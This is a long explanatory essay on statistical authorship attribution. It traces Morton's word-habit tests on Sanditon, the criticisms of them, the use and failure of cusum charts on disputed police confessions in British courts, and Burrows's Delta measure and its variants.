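Austen's own texts give a rough idea of how much clustering matters. Their chi-square value is 12.27 with 10 degrees of freedom, or about 1.2 per degree of freedom, and pure chance would average 1. So her counts vary only a little more than independent draws would. The admirer's value is 32.81, or 6.6 per degree of freedom. Even if clustering doubled the natural variation, that would be equivalent to about 16.4, which chance would exceed only about once in 170 tries. The difference between the two writers is probably real, but the evidence for it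 is much weaker than odds of 240,000 to one.

The use of "an" is a more specific weakness, because the sound of the next word decides whether a writer uses "a" or "an". In Austen's chapters "an" makes up 12.5% of the two forms, and in the admirer's it makes up 26%, so the admirer more often put a word that begins with a vowel sound after the article. That might reflect a real taste for certain adjectives, but a couple of chapters that keep mentioning an uncle or an invitation would have the same effect. If "a" and "an" count as one word, the chi-square value falls from 32.81 to 18.5 with 4 degrees of freedom. Chance would produce a value at least that large about once in 1,000 tries, so the result is still significant.

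Treating the six words as three of Morton's proportional pairs weakens the result further. "An" as a share of all uses of "a" and "an" differs significantly between Austen and the admirer, with a chi-square value of 12.9. The values for "this" and "that" (3.1) and "with" and "without" (3.0) are both below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. So only "a" and "an" separate the two writers, and the choice between them depends on the next word. The admirer's low count for "that" is noticeable only when compared with the other five words.

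"That" has several grammatical functions. It can introduce a clause ("she thought that he was ill"), stand for a noun ("the house that he built") or point to something ("that house"). Morton's team found that the use of "this" and "that" was inconsistent within a single writer's work unless they separated the words by function, but the *Sanditon* table counts all the uses together. A passage of reported speech could therefore raise the count for "that" without any change of author.

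Morton also chose the chapters and the habits. If he had used two other chapters by the admirer, he might have counted 20 instances of "an" instead of 29. The nine significant habits came from a larger set of tests, so a few of them could be due to chance, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a result as strong as the one for the six words.

Finally, a significant difference does not identify an author. Everyone already knew that Austen had not written the later chapters, so the counts only had to be consistent with that. If someone found the same chapters unsigned, the test would suggest that they differed from three samples of Austen by more than those samples differed from one another. It could not establish whether the cause was a different writer, a different century or, if Austen had written them, an illness or a change of plan. To judge that, a tester would need to know how often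 genuine Austen chapters fail the test and how often chapters by other novelists pass it. Three Austen samples and the work of one admirer are too few to estimate either rate.

### Smith's criticisms

Wilfrid Smith, a lecturer in computing at the University of Ulster who published as M. W. A. Smith, became the most persistent critic of Morton's method. He mostly criticized its use by Morton and Thomas Merriam on Elizabethan and Jacobean plays. Merriam had taken up the tests to divide plays between Shakespeare and other writers.

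Morton and Smith disagreed over *Pericles*. Some scholars think that Shakespeare wrote only the last three acts, but Morton and his colleagues compared these with the first two and found no significant difference. Smith added up the results of twenty of their tests and did find one. It came from two habits, starting a sentence with "and" and following "to" with "the". The two men's results for "and" differed because Smith treated colons and semicolons as ends of sentences and Morton did not. For "to the", Morton's team had a significant value of 5.63 in its own table but did not comment on it.

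Horton also describes a check similar to Ellison's, from Smith's *An investigation of Morton's method to distinguish Elizabethan playwrights* (1985). Merriam had divided *Henry VIII* among several writers by regrouping its scenes until the difference between the groups was as large as possible. Smith cut Shakespeare's *The Winter's Tale* into fourteen parts and tried all 1,716 ways of setting seven of them against the other seven. About one in three gave a difference that was significant at the 5% level, when a test that worked as intended should have given only about one in twenty for a play by one author. A tester who chose the right grouping could therefore have "found" a second author in a play that Shakespeare wrote alone.

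The enormous odds bothered Smith as well. Morton and Metz had compared three Shakespeare plays with two by George Peele and put the probability that they belonged together at less than one in ten thousand million. In *Attribution by Statistics*, Smith (1990) asks readers to imagine someone who drinks six cups of tea a day and spills one in a million, which works out to about one spill every 456 years. At Morton and Metz's odds, a spill would happen less than once in four million years. Smith thought that researchers who offered such figures for such an uncertain subject had been "mesmerised by their arithmetic".

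Horton thinks Morton reached the figure by multiplying the probabilities from the significant tests. That would be valid only if the tests were independent and had not been selected for being significant. If someone runs 100 tests on two texts by the same author, about five will be significant at the 5% level by chance. Multiplying five probabilities of 0.05 gives odds of more than three million to one against a single author.

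There was also little evidence that the tests were independent. Morton had looked for correlations among them in twenty chapters of *The Antiquary* and found no more than chance would explain. Horton could find no other published check of their independence in English, and every later study that assumed it seemed to rest on those twenty chapters.

Smith's more basic demand was that a tester first establish whether a test can tell writers apart. He applied it to two researchers who had compared Spanish plays by Tirso de Molina using 44 common words. When Smith ran chi-square tests on their counts, comparing acts of the same play gave values from 176 to 352, and comparing acts of different plays gave values from 187 to 422. With about 35 degrees of freedom, anything above about 50 is significant, so by Morton's standard every act would need a different author. Because the two ranges overlap,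 a large value also did not show whether two acts came from the same play.

Smith wanted to keep the chi-square test but treat its value as a rough measure of similarity rather than a probability. To test whether different people wrote the two halves of a play, he proposed computing the value for the two halves, then for two new samples, each containing the same mixture of both halves. A much lower value for the mixed samples would support the theory of two authors. Merriam objected that a statistical procedure should not end in a personal judgement about what counts as much lower.

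Morton and Merriam both answered Smith in print, and Horton says the exchange strained some tempers. In later papers, Morton described habits as "biological material" and wrote that composers, being human, could always depart from their usual patterns. He and Michaelson also conceded, in private discussions with Horton, that nobody yet knew a valid way to combine the results of many tests. Morton suggested a standard formula for pooling probabilities, but it also assumes that the tests are independent.

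Horton's own results carry some weight because he was working in Michaelson's department and was on friendly terms with Morton. He counted 30 collocations and five proportional pairs in 24 plays by Shakespeare and eight by John Fletcher. The habits varied more within each playwright's work than earlier studies had found, and some of them were correlated. The best collocations also separated the two men less well than most of the individual words in them, which contradicts one of the main arguments for using collocations.

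He got better results from the rates of individual words than from chi-square tests on pairs of neighbouring words, which had been Morton's main innovation in English. He also used a better statistical method for the word rates, one that made no assumption about how the counts were distributed and could leave a scene undecided. It assigned 95% of 459 scenes of at least 500 words to the right playwright, got two wrong and left 4.8% undecided. In the late 1980s John Burrows, an Australian scholar who had started with the speech of Austen's characters, was also working with plain counts of very common words.

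### *Sanditon* again, by sentence structure

In 2024 Todd Moon and Jacob Gunther, two electrical engineers at Utah State University, re-examined *Sanditon* using grammar instead of word frequencies. They used a parser, a program that breaks a sentence into nested phrases and draws the result as a branching tree, and then deleted the words, leaving only the grammatical structure. "The subsisting federal government", for example, becomes a noun phrase made of a determiner, two adjectives and a noun. They counted how often small pieces of these trees occurred, on the theory that nobody imitating another writer could keep track of such patterns.

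Austen's part has 26,342 words in 1,176 sentences, and the admirer's has 55,453 words in 2,559 sentences. The averages are 22.4 and 21.7 words per sentence, so Yule's measure, sentence length, would hardly have separated them. Moon and Gunther split Austen's text into two segments and the admirer's into four, each of roughly 13,000 to 14,000 words. They removed one segment at a time, averaged each writer's remaining segments, and assigned the removed segment to the writer whose average was closer.

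With pieces of tree two or three levels deep, the method assigned all six segments correctly, however many of the most common pieces it counted. Simple counts of parts of speech also got all six right. Pieces four levels deep produced one or two errors. Compressing the counts into a few dimensions had greatly improved the method on the Federalist Papers, where without this step it misclassified at least 15 of the 85. On *Sanditon*, the same step caused more errors as the number of dimensions grew, and with five dimensions the method assigned at least five of the six segments to the wrong writer.

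*Sanditon* was therefore easier to attribute than the Federalist Papers, even though its second author was trying to copy the first. Moon and Gunther took this as a sign that grammatical structure is hard to fake. Their result somewhat supports Morton's view that imitators miss habits they don't notice, and it comes from features that don't depend on which words Morton chose to test.

But there were only six segments, all from one book, and Austen's two come from its opening. The opening of a novel introduces people and places, while later chapters may have more dialogue and action, so the segments might differ because of their place in the story rather than their author. Moon and Gunther could have tested this by checking whether the first third of a single-author novel separated from the rest, as Ellison and Smith did with Joyce and Shakespeare. They also did not check whether Austen's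 segments resembled her other novels more than the admirer's did. The admirer was writing to please readers in 1975 and was not trying to fool a parser.

The method is also best suited to large documents, because many of the tree pieces are rare, and Moon and Gunther say that each needs to occur several times before its count means much. Even their smallest segment is several times as long as the two chapters of *Sanditon* that Morton took from each writer.

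## Cumulative-sum charts and disputed confessions in court

A confession is usually much shorter than a chapter of *Sanditon*, and a wrong judgement about who composed it can keep an innocent person in prison. Before British police forces taped their interviews, an officer wrote down what a suspect said and later swore in court that the record was accurate. A suspect who denied having said it had only his own word to set against the officer's. Suspects called the invention of such records "verballing", according to Ralph Morton, Chiang and Coulthard, in *Forensic Linguistics in the United Kingdom*. (Ralph Morton is not the A. Q. Morton who tested Paul's letters.)

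In 1968, the linguist Jan Svartvik studied four statements that Timothy Evans had supposedly dictated to the police, incriminating himself in the killing of his wife and baby daughter. Svartvik found that the incriminating parts differed measurably in grammar from the parts that nobody contested. Coulthard (2004) recounts in *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* that Evans's landlord turned out to be the murderer.

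The statement of Derek Bentley, who was hanged in 1953, aged 19, for the murder of a policeman, raised the same doubt. Lancaster University's *Case notes* (2018) reproduce its opening, in which "tonight" is followed by the date in brackets. Nobody talks like that, so someone tidied the wording at least a little. Word frequencies in such a record partly reflect the habits of whoever wrote it down.

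A. Q. Morton's earlier word tests worked best on long samples, but a pair such as "and the" may occur only once or twice in a confession. According to University of Wales Press's description of *Analysing for Authorship*, a book by Morton's collaborator Jill Farringdon, Morton invented a new method in 1988. It needed only a few dozen sentences.

### Drawing the chart

A cusum chart plots the running total of differences from an average. Factories use it for quality control, because a machine that drifts slightly out of adjustment makes many small errors in the same direction, which show up as a slope in the running total. Holmes and Tweedie (1995), in *Forensic Stylometry*, explain how Morton applied it to authorship. He claimed that each person has habits, such as using words of two or three letters at a certain rate, and keeps to them in both writing and speech. The tester draws one line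 for sentence length and another for the habit. If one person produced the whole text, the two lines should rise and fall together.

Suppose a statement has ten sentences. The suspect dictated the first six, in which 28 of the 70 words (40%) have two or three letters. An officer added the last four, in which 12 of the 50 words (24%) do. The whole statement averages 12 words and 4 of these short words per sentence.

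| Sentence | Words | Running total, words | Short words | Running total, short words | Same total × 1.25 | Gap between lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | −3 | 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 12 | −3 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
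| 9 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first sentence has 10 words, two below the average, so the sentence-length line starts at −2. The second has 15, three above the average, which brings the line up to 1. The tester does the same with the number of short words in each sentence. Both lines must finish at zero, because differences from an average always cancel out.

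The two lines are on different scales because a sentence has more words in total than short words. Morton stretched the habit line, here the short-word line, until it covered the same range as the sentence-length line. In this example, the sentence-length line runs from −3 to 2, a range of 5, and the short-word line runs from 0 to 4, a range of 4, so the tester multiplies the short-word totals by 5/4, or 1.25.

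The widest gap between the lines is 7, after sentence 6, where the officer took over. Morton counted a habit as consistent if the widest gap was smaller than the largest jump between neighbouring points on a line. The largest jump here is 4, so his rule correctly attributes the statement to two people.

### Scales, transparencies and the reader's eye

Morton also told users to put the habit line on a transparent sheet and slide it over the other line to see whether the two matched. Sliding the short-word line down by 3.5 shrinks the widest gap from 7 to 3.5. That is smaller than the largest jump, so the same ten sentences now seem to have one author.

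The choice of scale matters as much. A tester could reasonably multiply the short-word totals by 3, since short words make up a third of the average sentence. The widest gap is then 14, and sliding can reduce it only to 7. The largest jump is 6, so the test again indicates two authors.

R. A. Hardcastle, a document examiner trained at the British government's Home Office, thought the rule about jumps made no sense. The largest jump usually depends on the longest sentence in the text, which has nothing to do with whether someone else wrote part of it. The lines also stray furthest from zero in the middle of a chart, because they must return to it at the end. If sentence lengths vary independently with variance σ², the variance of the running total after *i* of *n* sentences is *i*σ²(1 − *i*/*n*). In a text of 100 sentences, the line is typically about five times as far from zero at sentence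 50 as at sentence 1, even if the writing hasn't changed.

Holmes and Tweedie found that the position of an insertion also affected whether it was visible on the chart. They took 25 sentences from Jack London's *The Sea-Wolf* and invented a habit that made up half of each sentence, except in one run of five sentences, where it made up a quarter. The lines separated when that run came in the first 15 sentences, barely separated when it came in sentences 16 to 20, and almost coincided when it came in the last five.

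Some published charts used scales that made one conclusion look more natural. In 1993 a newspaper reported a cusum analysis of leaked telephone recordings, supposedly of the Prince of Wales, the Princess of Wales and Camilla Parker-Bowles. The analyst found "significant divergences" in the charts for the prince and princess but not in the chart for Parker-Bowles. Holmes and Tweedie point out that the vertical scale of her chart was compressed to about half that of the others, which makes any gap look smaller.

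Morton and Michaelson also reused *Sanditon*. They charted the fifty sentences around the point where Austen's text stops, 23 by Austen and 27 by the admirer, and called the gap at the join clear and "irreconcilable". Holmes and Tweedie redrew the chart and saw that gap, but they also saw others. When they charted Austen's 23 sentences alone, the result suggested, by Morton's own standard, that someone else had taken over between sentences 11 and 21. Morton and Michaelson knew in advance where the join was, and they had drawn their chart on a larger scale, which made the earlier gaps look minor.

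Testers could also choose which sentences to include. Morton and another of his collaborators, Michael Farringdon, once analysed the same text independently and left out different sentences. Farringdon dropped one because he considered it a list, but Morton kept it, and other sentences with a similar structure stayed in.

### McCrossen and the cases that followed

Defence lawyers took up the method quickly. In July 1991 the Court of Appeal in London heard the case of Tommy McCrossen, who disputed his confession. Morton and Farringdon combined sentences from the confession with a similar number of McCrossen's own, and claimed that the lines on the resulting chart "unmistakably separated". According to Holmes and Tweedie, this evidence was vital in persuading the judges that McCrossen's conviction was wrong.

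Lawyers then used cusum charts at the trial of Frank Beck in Leicester that November and at the trial of Vincent Connell in Dublin in December. The charts also featured in the case of Nicky Kelly, whom the Irish government pardoned in April 1992. In most cases the argument was that the police had inserted incriminating sentences into a statement that was otherwise the suspect's. Holmes and Tweedie credit the charts with swaying a court only in McCrossen's case. Kelly's pardon was a government decision, not a court's finding about the method.

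The run of cases ended in 1993, when the court in *The Queen v. Peter Mitchell* ruled against cusum evidence. The textbook *An Introduction to Forensic Linguistics* reports that Morton has not given evidence since, though some of his collaborators continued to do so outside the United Kingdom. It also quotes a 1994 survey of the method's history in the courts, in which Robertson and colleagues concluded that cusum seemed to have won acquittals only "where the prosecution was unprepared to deal with it".

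English rules made that possible. As Coulthard explains, British courts ask whether a witness has expert knowledge, not whether the method is sound. American courts at the time used the *Frye* test, which admitted only techniques that scientists generally accepted. In 1993 the US Supreme Court replaced it in federal courts with the *Daubert* criteria, under which judges also consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed and how often it is wrong. Morton and his colleagues had published the method only in technical reports and legal journals, and their evidence for it consisted of examples in which the charts appeared to work.

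### What happened when others tested it

The psychologist David Canter (1992) measured how well the two lines matched on more than a hundred charts. He used Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of numbers rank in the same order, and counted 0.9 or above as a sign of one author. By this test, 48% of the texts by a single author appeared to have several, and 65% of the texts Canter had assembled from different authors appeared to have one. He also tested uncontested statements and personal accounts, the closest match to what a court would see, and 29% of those with a single author appeared to have several.

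A correlation below 0.9 occurred in 35% of the mixed texts and 48% of the single-author texts, which gives a likelihood ratio for mixed authorship of 35/48, or about 0.73. A poor match between the lines was therefore slightly better evidence for one author than for two. Robertson and a colleague analysed Canter's results in a similar way and judged the method worthless as evidence.

Canter also tested reading the charts by eye, as Morton did. A research assistant sympathetic to Morton's claims examined the charts without knowing where the texts came from. The assistant judged between 62% and 68% of the charts as showing mixed authorship in every group, whether the texts were by one person or several, written or spoken.

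Hardcastle tried to make the charts easier to read by plotting, for each sentence, the difference between the actual number of habit words and the number expected at the text's average rate. In texts by one author, this difference varied considerably from sentence to sentence, and more in speech than in writing. A few sentences in a row with more or fewer habit words than expected could therefore look like an insertion. Because the totals accumulate, a gap that opened there also carried over into later sentences.

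Pieter de Haan and Erik Schils simulated the task that mattered most in court, finding where an insertion began. They joined two samples with different habit rates and added random variation like that of real sentences. In an ideal text, the distance between the lines changes direction at the join, as it does after sentence 6 in the invented statement. With realistic variation, they located the join correctly in only 13 of 100 simulations using one estimate of that variation and 15 of 100 using another.

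### A version without the eye

Michael Hilton and David Holmes (1993) tried to fix the method with a weighted cusum, which draws one line instead of two, so the tester cannot stretch or slide one line to fit the other. For each sentence, the tester subtracts the expected number of habit words from the actual number, then keeps a running total. In the invented statement, a third of the words are short, so the 10 words of sentence 1 should include 3.33 short ones. They include 4, so the line starts at 0.67. It climbs to 4.67 at sentence 6 and then falls back to zero.

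The tester can also compare the habit's rate in the two parts with a t-test, which divides the difference between the rates by the difference that ordinary variation between sentences would produce. Holmes and Tweedie illustrate the test with 20 sentences by one writer and 21 by another. Nouns made up 21.85% of the words in one sample and 22.51% in the other, which gives a t-value of 0.22. The value would have to exceed 2.056 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test did not detect the change of author.

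Hilton and Holmes ran 18 tests on samples of about 30 sentences each from three books by Ian Fleming and *Colonel Sun*, a James Bond novel that Kingsley Amis wrote in imitation of Fleming. They got 5 of the 18 right when they read Morton's charts by eye and 8 right with the weighted version. Tossing a coin would get about 9 right. On samples from the Federalist Papers, the weighted version was right in 14 of 30 cases. It performed best with words that begin with a vowel (70%) and worst with nouns (20%).

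The weighted cumulative-sum test also found no significant difference between Austen's part of *Sanditon* and her admirer's on any of three habits, although Morton's earlier counts of "an" and "that" had distinguished the two writers. Hilton and Holmes then joined complete Austen novels in pairs and tested the use of words that begin with a vowel. Only half of the results correctly indicated one author. More text should have helped if Austen used these words at a steady rate, but her rate drifted even within *Mansfield Park*.

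Canter and Chester (1997), in *Investigation into the claim of weighted Cusum in authorship attribution studies*, tested the new weighted version on three texts from each of seven authors. According to *An Introduction to Forensic Linguistics*, they used each text in its original form, with eight sentences inserted from another text by the same author, and with eight sentences inserted from a different author, for a total of 63 samples. The analysis classified only three samples as the work of more than one person, and in all three the inserted sentences were by the same author. It missed all 21 insertions by a different author, so a court using it would have accepted every doctored statement in the set. Canter's earlier study, by contrast, had found too many false alarms.

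### Speech, writing and the person

In *A critical examination of assumptions underlying the cusum technique of forensic linguistics* (1994), Sandford, Aked and colleagues tested the assumption that a person's language habits stay the same. They asked students to watch a short video and then describe it both in writing and aloud. Four of the five habits they measured differed significantly between the two versions. Nouns were more common in writing, while short words and words that begin with a vowel were more common in speech. The fifth habit, using words that begin with a vowel and do not have two or three letters, did not differ significantly.

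Linguists already knew that speech contains more grammatical words and fewer content words than writing, and the results fit that pattern. As evidence for the opposite view, Morton and Farringdon compared part of a police interview with one of the Birmingham Six, the men convicted of the 1974 pub bombings, with a personal letter he wrote many years later. They found his habits consistent, but a single comparison could easily give that result by chance.

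Sandford and colleagues also found that the habits varied as much within one person as between people. They tested the charts by inserting 10 sentences into sets of 15. The inserted sentences came from either the same author or a different one, and their habit rates were either close to or far from those of the original set. How well the lines matched depended on the gap between the rates, but did not depend significantly on whether the author was the same. A cusum chart can therefore detect a change in the rate of short words. In a confession, that change might come from a policeman's additions, or equally from the suspect switching from telling a story to answering questions.

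Somers reported a similar result for Lewis Carroll in *An Attempt to Use Weighted Cusums to Identify Sublanguages* (1998). The weighted cusum test did not identify Carroll's children's writing, mathematical works, letters and diaries as the work of one author, but it seemed to group them by genre or topic.

### The case for the defence

Morton rejected the findings of Sandford and colleagues, writing in 1995 that they had not drawn proper cusum charts, so "it is not my technique which they are examining". The objection has some force against Canter's correlations and the weighted version, since Morton used neither. It is weaker against Hilton and Holmes's reading of ordinary charts, or against Canter's assistant, who wanted the method to succeed. If careful readers cannot get reliable answers by following the published instructions, a jury has no way to check the answers of an expert who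 says he can.

Jill Farringdon's 1996 book defends the method as objective and valid across genres and periods. When critics complained that nobody could explain why it worked, she replied that courts had relied on fingerprints for over half a century before anyone could explain their scientific basis. She is right that a method can be useful before anyone understands it. But its reliability then has to be shown in trials where the tester does not know the answer, and in the trials that Canter, Hilton, Holmes and others ran, the charts did about as well as guessing.

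The method's supporters did not give up. In *stylometrics in the courts*, a 2001 message to an academic mailing list, Michael Farringdon names four people, including himself and Morton, who had given stylometric evidence in courts in various countries. In her book, Jill Farringdon also applies the method to Derek Bentley's confession and concludes that he did not make it. Bentley may well not have spoken those words as written, but the chart is not evidence of that, because it cannot tell one author from two.

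### What persuaded the courts instead

Some of the strongest evidence against police records was physical rather than stylistic. Writing on one sheet of paper leaves faint dents in the sheet beneath, and a laboratory test known as ESDA makes them visible, which can reveal that someone added or rewrote a page later. LCCSA's *R v McIlkenny* (1991), a case note from a London solicitors' association, records the test's use in the appeal that freed the Birmingham Six in March 1991. Ralph Morton and colleagues say the appeal also drew on Coulthard's linguistic evidence. Judges could also exclude a doubtful record. Tan (1992), in *Undercover evidence and confession inadmissible*, reports a case in which the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge should have excluded an interview that police had not recorded at the time, because nobody could rule out that they had fabricated it.

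Linguists meanwhile began asking whether someone had copied one text from another, a simpler question than whether two texts had the same style. Patrick Molloy was one of four men convicted of killing a 13-year-old newspaper boy, Carl Bridgewater, in 1978. Molloy said a policeman had told him what to say in his confession. The police produced notes of an interview that they said took place just before the confession, and much of the wording in the two documents was identical. At the trial, the prosecution argued that the matching words proved both documents reliable, and the defence argued that they proved one was a fake.

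People rarely repeat themselves word for word, which favours the defence. Coulthard cites an experiment in which people could recall at most 25% of the gist and 5% of the wording of a five-minute conversation soon after taking part in it. In another, Brian Clifford gave people a single 24-word utterance, and most could repeat no more than 30% to 40% of it exactly.

Coulthard found that every word in Molloy's statement also appeared in the interview notes. Three students who had colluded on an essay shared 72 different words in their first 500, while three who had not colluded shared 13. In the notes, after Molloy supposedly said that the other men were shouting at each other, the officer asked "Who said what?" This is a strange response to shouting, but it makes sense if the officer already knew that the next line began "I heard Jimmy say". The judges never heard this analysis, because the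 Crown gave up the case shortly before the 1997 appeal, when document and handwriting examiners produced new evidence.

Robert Brown's appeal did use linguistic evidence. Brown had gone to prison for a murder in Manchester in 1977, and he said that his supposedly dictated confession was a string of his answers to police questions. Coulthard planned to show the judges how few words it takes to make an ordinary phrase unique. His example was "I asked her if I could carry her bags", which appeared in both the confession and the interview record. Google returned 7,770 results for "I asked her if I could", 7 when he added "carry", and none for the full phrase. The defence barrister thought the demonstration whimsical and left it out.

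The numbers would have needed care in any case, because a man describing the same evening twice has a reason to mention carrying her bags both times, while strangers writing on the web do not. Coulthard himself invited other researchers to measure how often such matches mislead. The court instead heard that the linguistic experts agreed the confession probably consisted partly of answers to police questions, as Brown had said. Casemine's *Regina v. Brown*, a summary of the judgment, also lists the later corruption conviction of the detective who wrote down the statement, and fibre evidence, never disclosed at the trial, that pointed to another man. The court quashed Brown's conviction because of all three together.

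## Burrows's Delta and tests checked on known authors

John Burrows, a professor of English at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales, began with the question of how Jane Austen made her characters sound different from one another, rather than with a disputed text. For *Computation into Criticism* (1987), he put her six novels and *Sanditon* on a computer and studied their thirty or so most common words. Marilyn Butler's 1987 review in the London Review of Books lists them by type: eight personal pronouns, six auxiliary verbs, five prepositions, three conjunctions, two adverbs, the two articles, and "to", "that", "for" and "all". By Burrows's count, these words make up about two-fifths of an Austen novel.

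### Austen's characters

Burrows counted the speech of 47 characters who have more than 2,000 words each, and added Eleanor Tilney from *Northanger Abbey*, who falls 62 words short. The counts mostly fit what a reader would guess. The sociable Admiral Croft in *Persuasion* says "we", "us" and "our" 24.58 times per thousand words, more than anyone else in Austen. Lady Catherine de Bourgh in *Pride and Prejudice* has the lowest rate, 2.13. Lydia Bennet, who likes telling stories about herself, uses "was" at eight times the rate of Mr Collins. He uses "her" at almost eight times Lydia's rate, largely because he talks so much about Lady Catherine.

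For comparison, Burrows added novels by Henry James, E. M. Forster and Virginia Woolf, and two modern imitations of Regency English: a Georgette Heyer romance and the admirer's ending to *Sanditon*. Austen's characters differed from one another more than Forster's did, and much more than James's. Still, Miss Bates and Henry Tilney, who sound very different, had enough in common that both would seem out of place in James or Forster. So dialogue could help identify an author, even though the author was inventing other people's voices.

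Butler thought Burrows had picked the wrong novels for comparison. All five appeared between 1899 and 1975, so the gap between Austen and writers such as Woolf may come partly, or even mostly, from changes in English since Austen's time. Burrows's later work gives this worry some support. In a summary of a study that compared more authors, Burrows wrote that the most striking general differences followed historical period and the author's sex.

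Burrows also rejected the idea that writers choose these words unconsciously. If Austen could give Collins and Lydia such different rates of "that", whether deliberately or by ear, then a good mimic might do something similar with a real person's habits. This counts against Morton's view that imitators cannot copy such habits.

### From single words to whole profiles

Morton tested one habit at a time and counted the significant differences. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts of the Apostles?* (Savoy, 2026) compares two Dickens novels, *Oliver Twist* and *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, to show that this method can mistake one author for two. "The" occurs about 63 times per thousand words in *Oliver Twist* and 47 times in *Edwin Drood*, and "I" occurs 8 and 15 times. These differences, and those for "is" and "was", are far outside the range that a standard test allows for one author.

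Burrows instead compared profiles, which list a text's rates for all the chosen words. He calculated the correlation between every two characters' profiles, which is high when both characters favour and avoid the same words. He then used an eigen analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation, to place all the characters on a map. Emma stood closest to Austen's own narration, with chatterers such as Harriet Smith towards one side and Collins towards the other. One odd word could shift a character's position only slightly.

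Profiles also use the fact that the frequencies of common words rise and fall together. Mosteller and Wallace had to correct their odds for this, but Burrows treats it as useful information in *Textual Analysis*. Texts that use "I" and "you" often, such as plays, also tend to have many simple auxiliary verbs, while texts that use "the" and "a" often, such as treatises, tend to have more prepositions.

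He compared the frequencies of 150 common words in forty English poems or long extracts, mostly from the late seventeenth century and all longer than 2,000 words. He used a cluster analysis, which joins the two most similar texts, then the next most similar, until all the texts are in one tree. Seventeen of the poems shared a poet with at least one other text in the set, and the analysis placed thirteen of these beside work by the same poet.

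Burrows then split the list and found that 69 connecting words and intensifiers, such as "but", "which" and "too", did about as well as all 150. Using 54 articles, pronouns and common verbs gave fourteen errors out of twenty instead of four or five. Burrows suspected that the frequencies of these words reflected the kind of poem rather than the poet. He had already tried many other ways of shortening the list without much success, so the 69 words may work better on these forty poems than on others.

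### How Delta works

In 2002 Burrows published Delta, a measure of the distance between two texts that reduces the comparison of profiles to one number. It works like this:

1. Take the *n* most frequent words in a reference corpus, a collection of comparable texts by various authors.
2. Work out each word's rate in every text, then its average rate and standard deviation across the corpus.
3. Convert each rate to a z-score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A z-score of 1 means that the text uses the word one standard deviation more often than the average text.
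4. For each candidate author, find the difference between the disputed text's z-score and the candidate's for every word, ignoring minus signs, and average these differences. This average is Delta.
5. Choose the candidate with the smallest Delta.

As a formula, where Q is the disputed text and A is the candidate:

Delta(Q, A) = (|z₁(Q) − z₁(A)| + … + |zₙ(Q) − zₙ(A)|) / n

In the following invented example *n* is only 3. The rates are per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

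| Word | Corpus average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 5 | 62 (0.4) | 62.5 (0.5) | 56 (−0.8) |
| of | 30 | 5 | 27 (−0.6) | 25 (−1.0) | 33 (0.6) |
| with | 8 | 2 | 9 (0.5) | 8.4 (0.2) | 10 (1.0) |

The disputed text differs from Author A by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.27. It differs from Author B by 1.2, 1.2 and 0.5, which average 0.97. Delta attributes the text to Author A because A's average is lower.

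Dividing by the standard deviation stops the most common words from outweighing the rest. A gap of two per thousand in "with" counts as much as a gap of five in "the", because "with" normally varies less. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, point out that the corpus average cancels out when the tester subtracts one z-score from another. The reference corpus therefore affects Delta only by supplying the word list and each word's standard deviation. A distance of 0.27 has no fixed meaning, because the same two texts would be a different distance apart with a different corpus.

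### Why it works, and its variants

Delta began as a rule of thumb, but in 2008 Shlomo Argamon showed that it is equivalent to choosing the most probable author under certain assumptions. These are that an author's rate for each word varies around a personal average, that the probability of a gap of *d* standard deviations falls in proportion to e^(−d), and that the words are independent. Multiplying the words' probabilities is then the same as adding up the gaps, so the author with the smallest total gap is the most probable. In the example, the totals are 0.8 for A and 2.9 for B, so the text is e^2.1, or about eight, times more probable if A wrote it. Words are not independent, though, and some authors vary more than others. These errors can affect the ranking much less than the factor of eight.

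Stefan Evert and colleagues found in 2017 that the pattern of a text's departures from the average identifies its author better than their size does. Suppose the writer of the disputed text also wrote a text with z-scores of 0.8, −1.2 and 1.0, double those of the disputed text. It shows the same habits more strongly, but Burrows's Delta puts the two texts 0.5 apart, which is farther than the disputed text is from Author A. A variant called Cosine Delta measures the angle between two profiles and ignores their size, so its distance between these two texts is zero. It also puts Author A closer than Author B to the disputed text, at distances of 0.10 and 1.15.

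Other variants change the weights or the word list. Quadratic Delta squares the differences, so a few large gaps matter more. Maciej Eder's version gives less weight to words further down the list. David Hoover removed personal pronouns and "culled" the list, deleting words that are common only because one or two texts use them heavily. No variant is best for every language and collection.

In their reinterpretation of Delta, Pronin and Kazartsev divide each word's rate by its standard deviation without first subtracting the mean. None of the results can be negative, so the tester can scale them to add up to 1 and treat a text as a probability distribution over words. The tester can then compare texts using measures from information theory, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions lies from a blend of both. Another of their measures ranks the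 words and compares the ranks.

The rank measure did about as well as Cosine Delta, and the Jensen–Shannon version matched or beat Burrows's original. The tests covered 75 novels each in English, French and German, and 639 Russian works by 89 authors from the eighteenth to the twenty-first centuries. The best results came from lists of the 500 to 2,000 most frequent words, far more than Burrows's thirty. A list of 2,000 words includes many nouns and verbs, so some of the extra accuracy may come from what authors write about. The Russian texts also tended to group by date.

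Their most practical addition is to break a distance down word by word. In the invented example, "of" accounts for half of the distance between the disputed text and Author A. When Pronin and Kazartsev used phrases instead of single words, Tolstoy stood out for phrases such as "years ago" and Dostoevsky for "some sort of" and "somehow". A literary scholar can judge from such a list whether it reflects style or subject.

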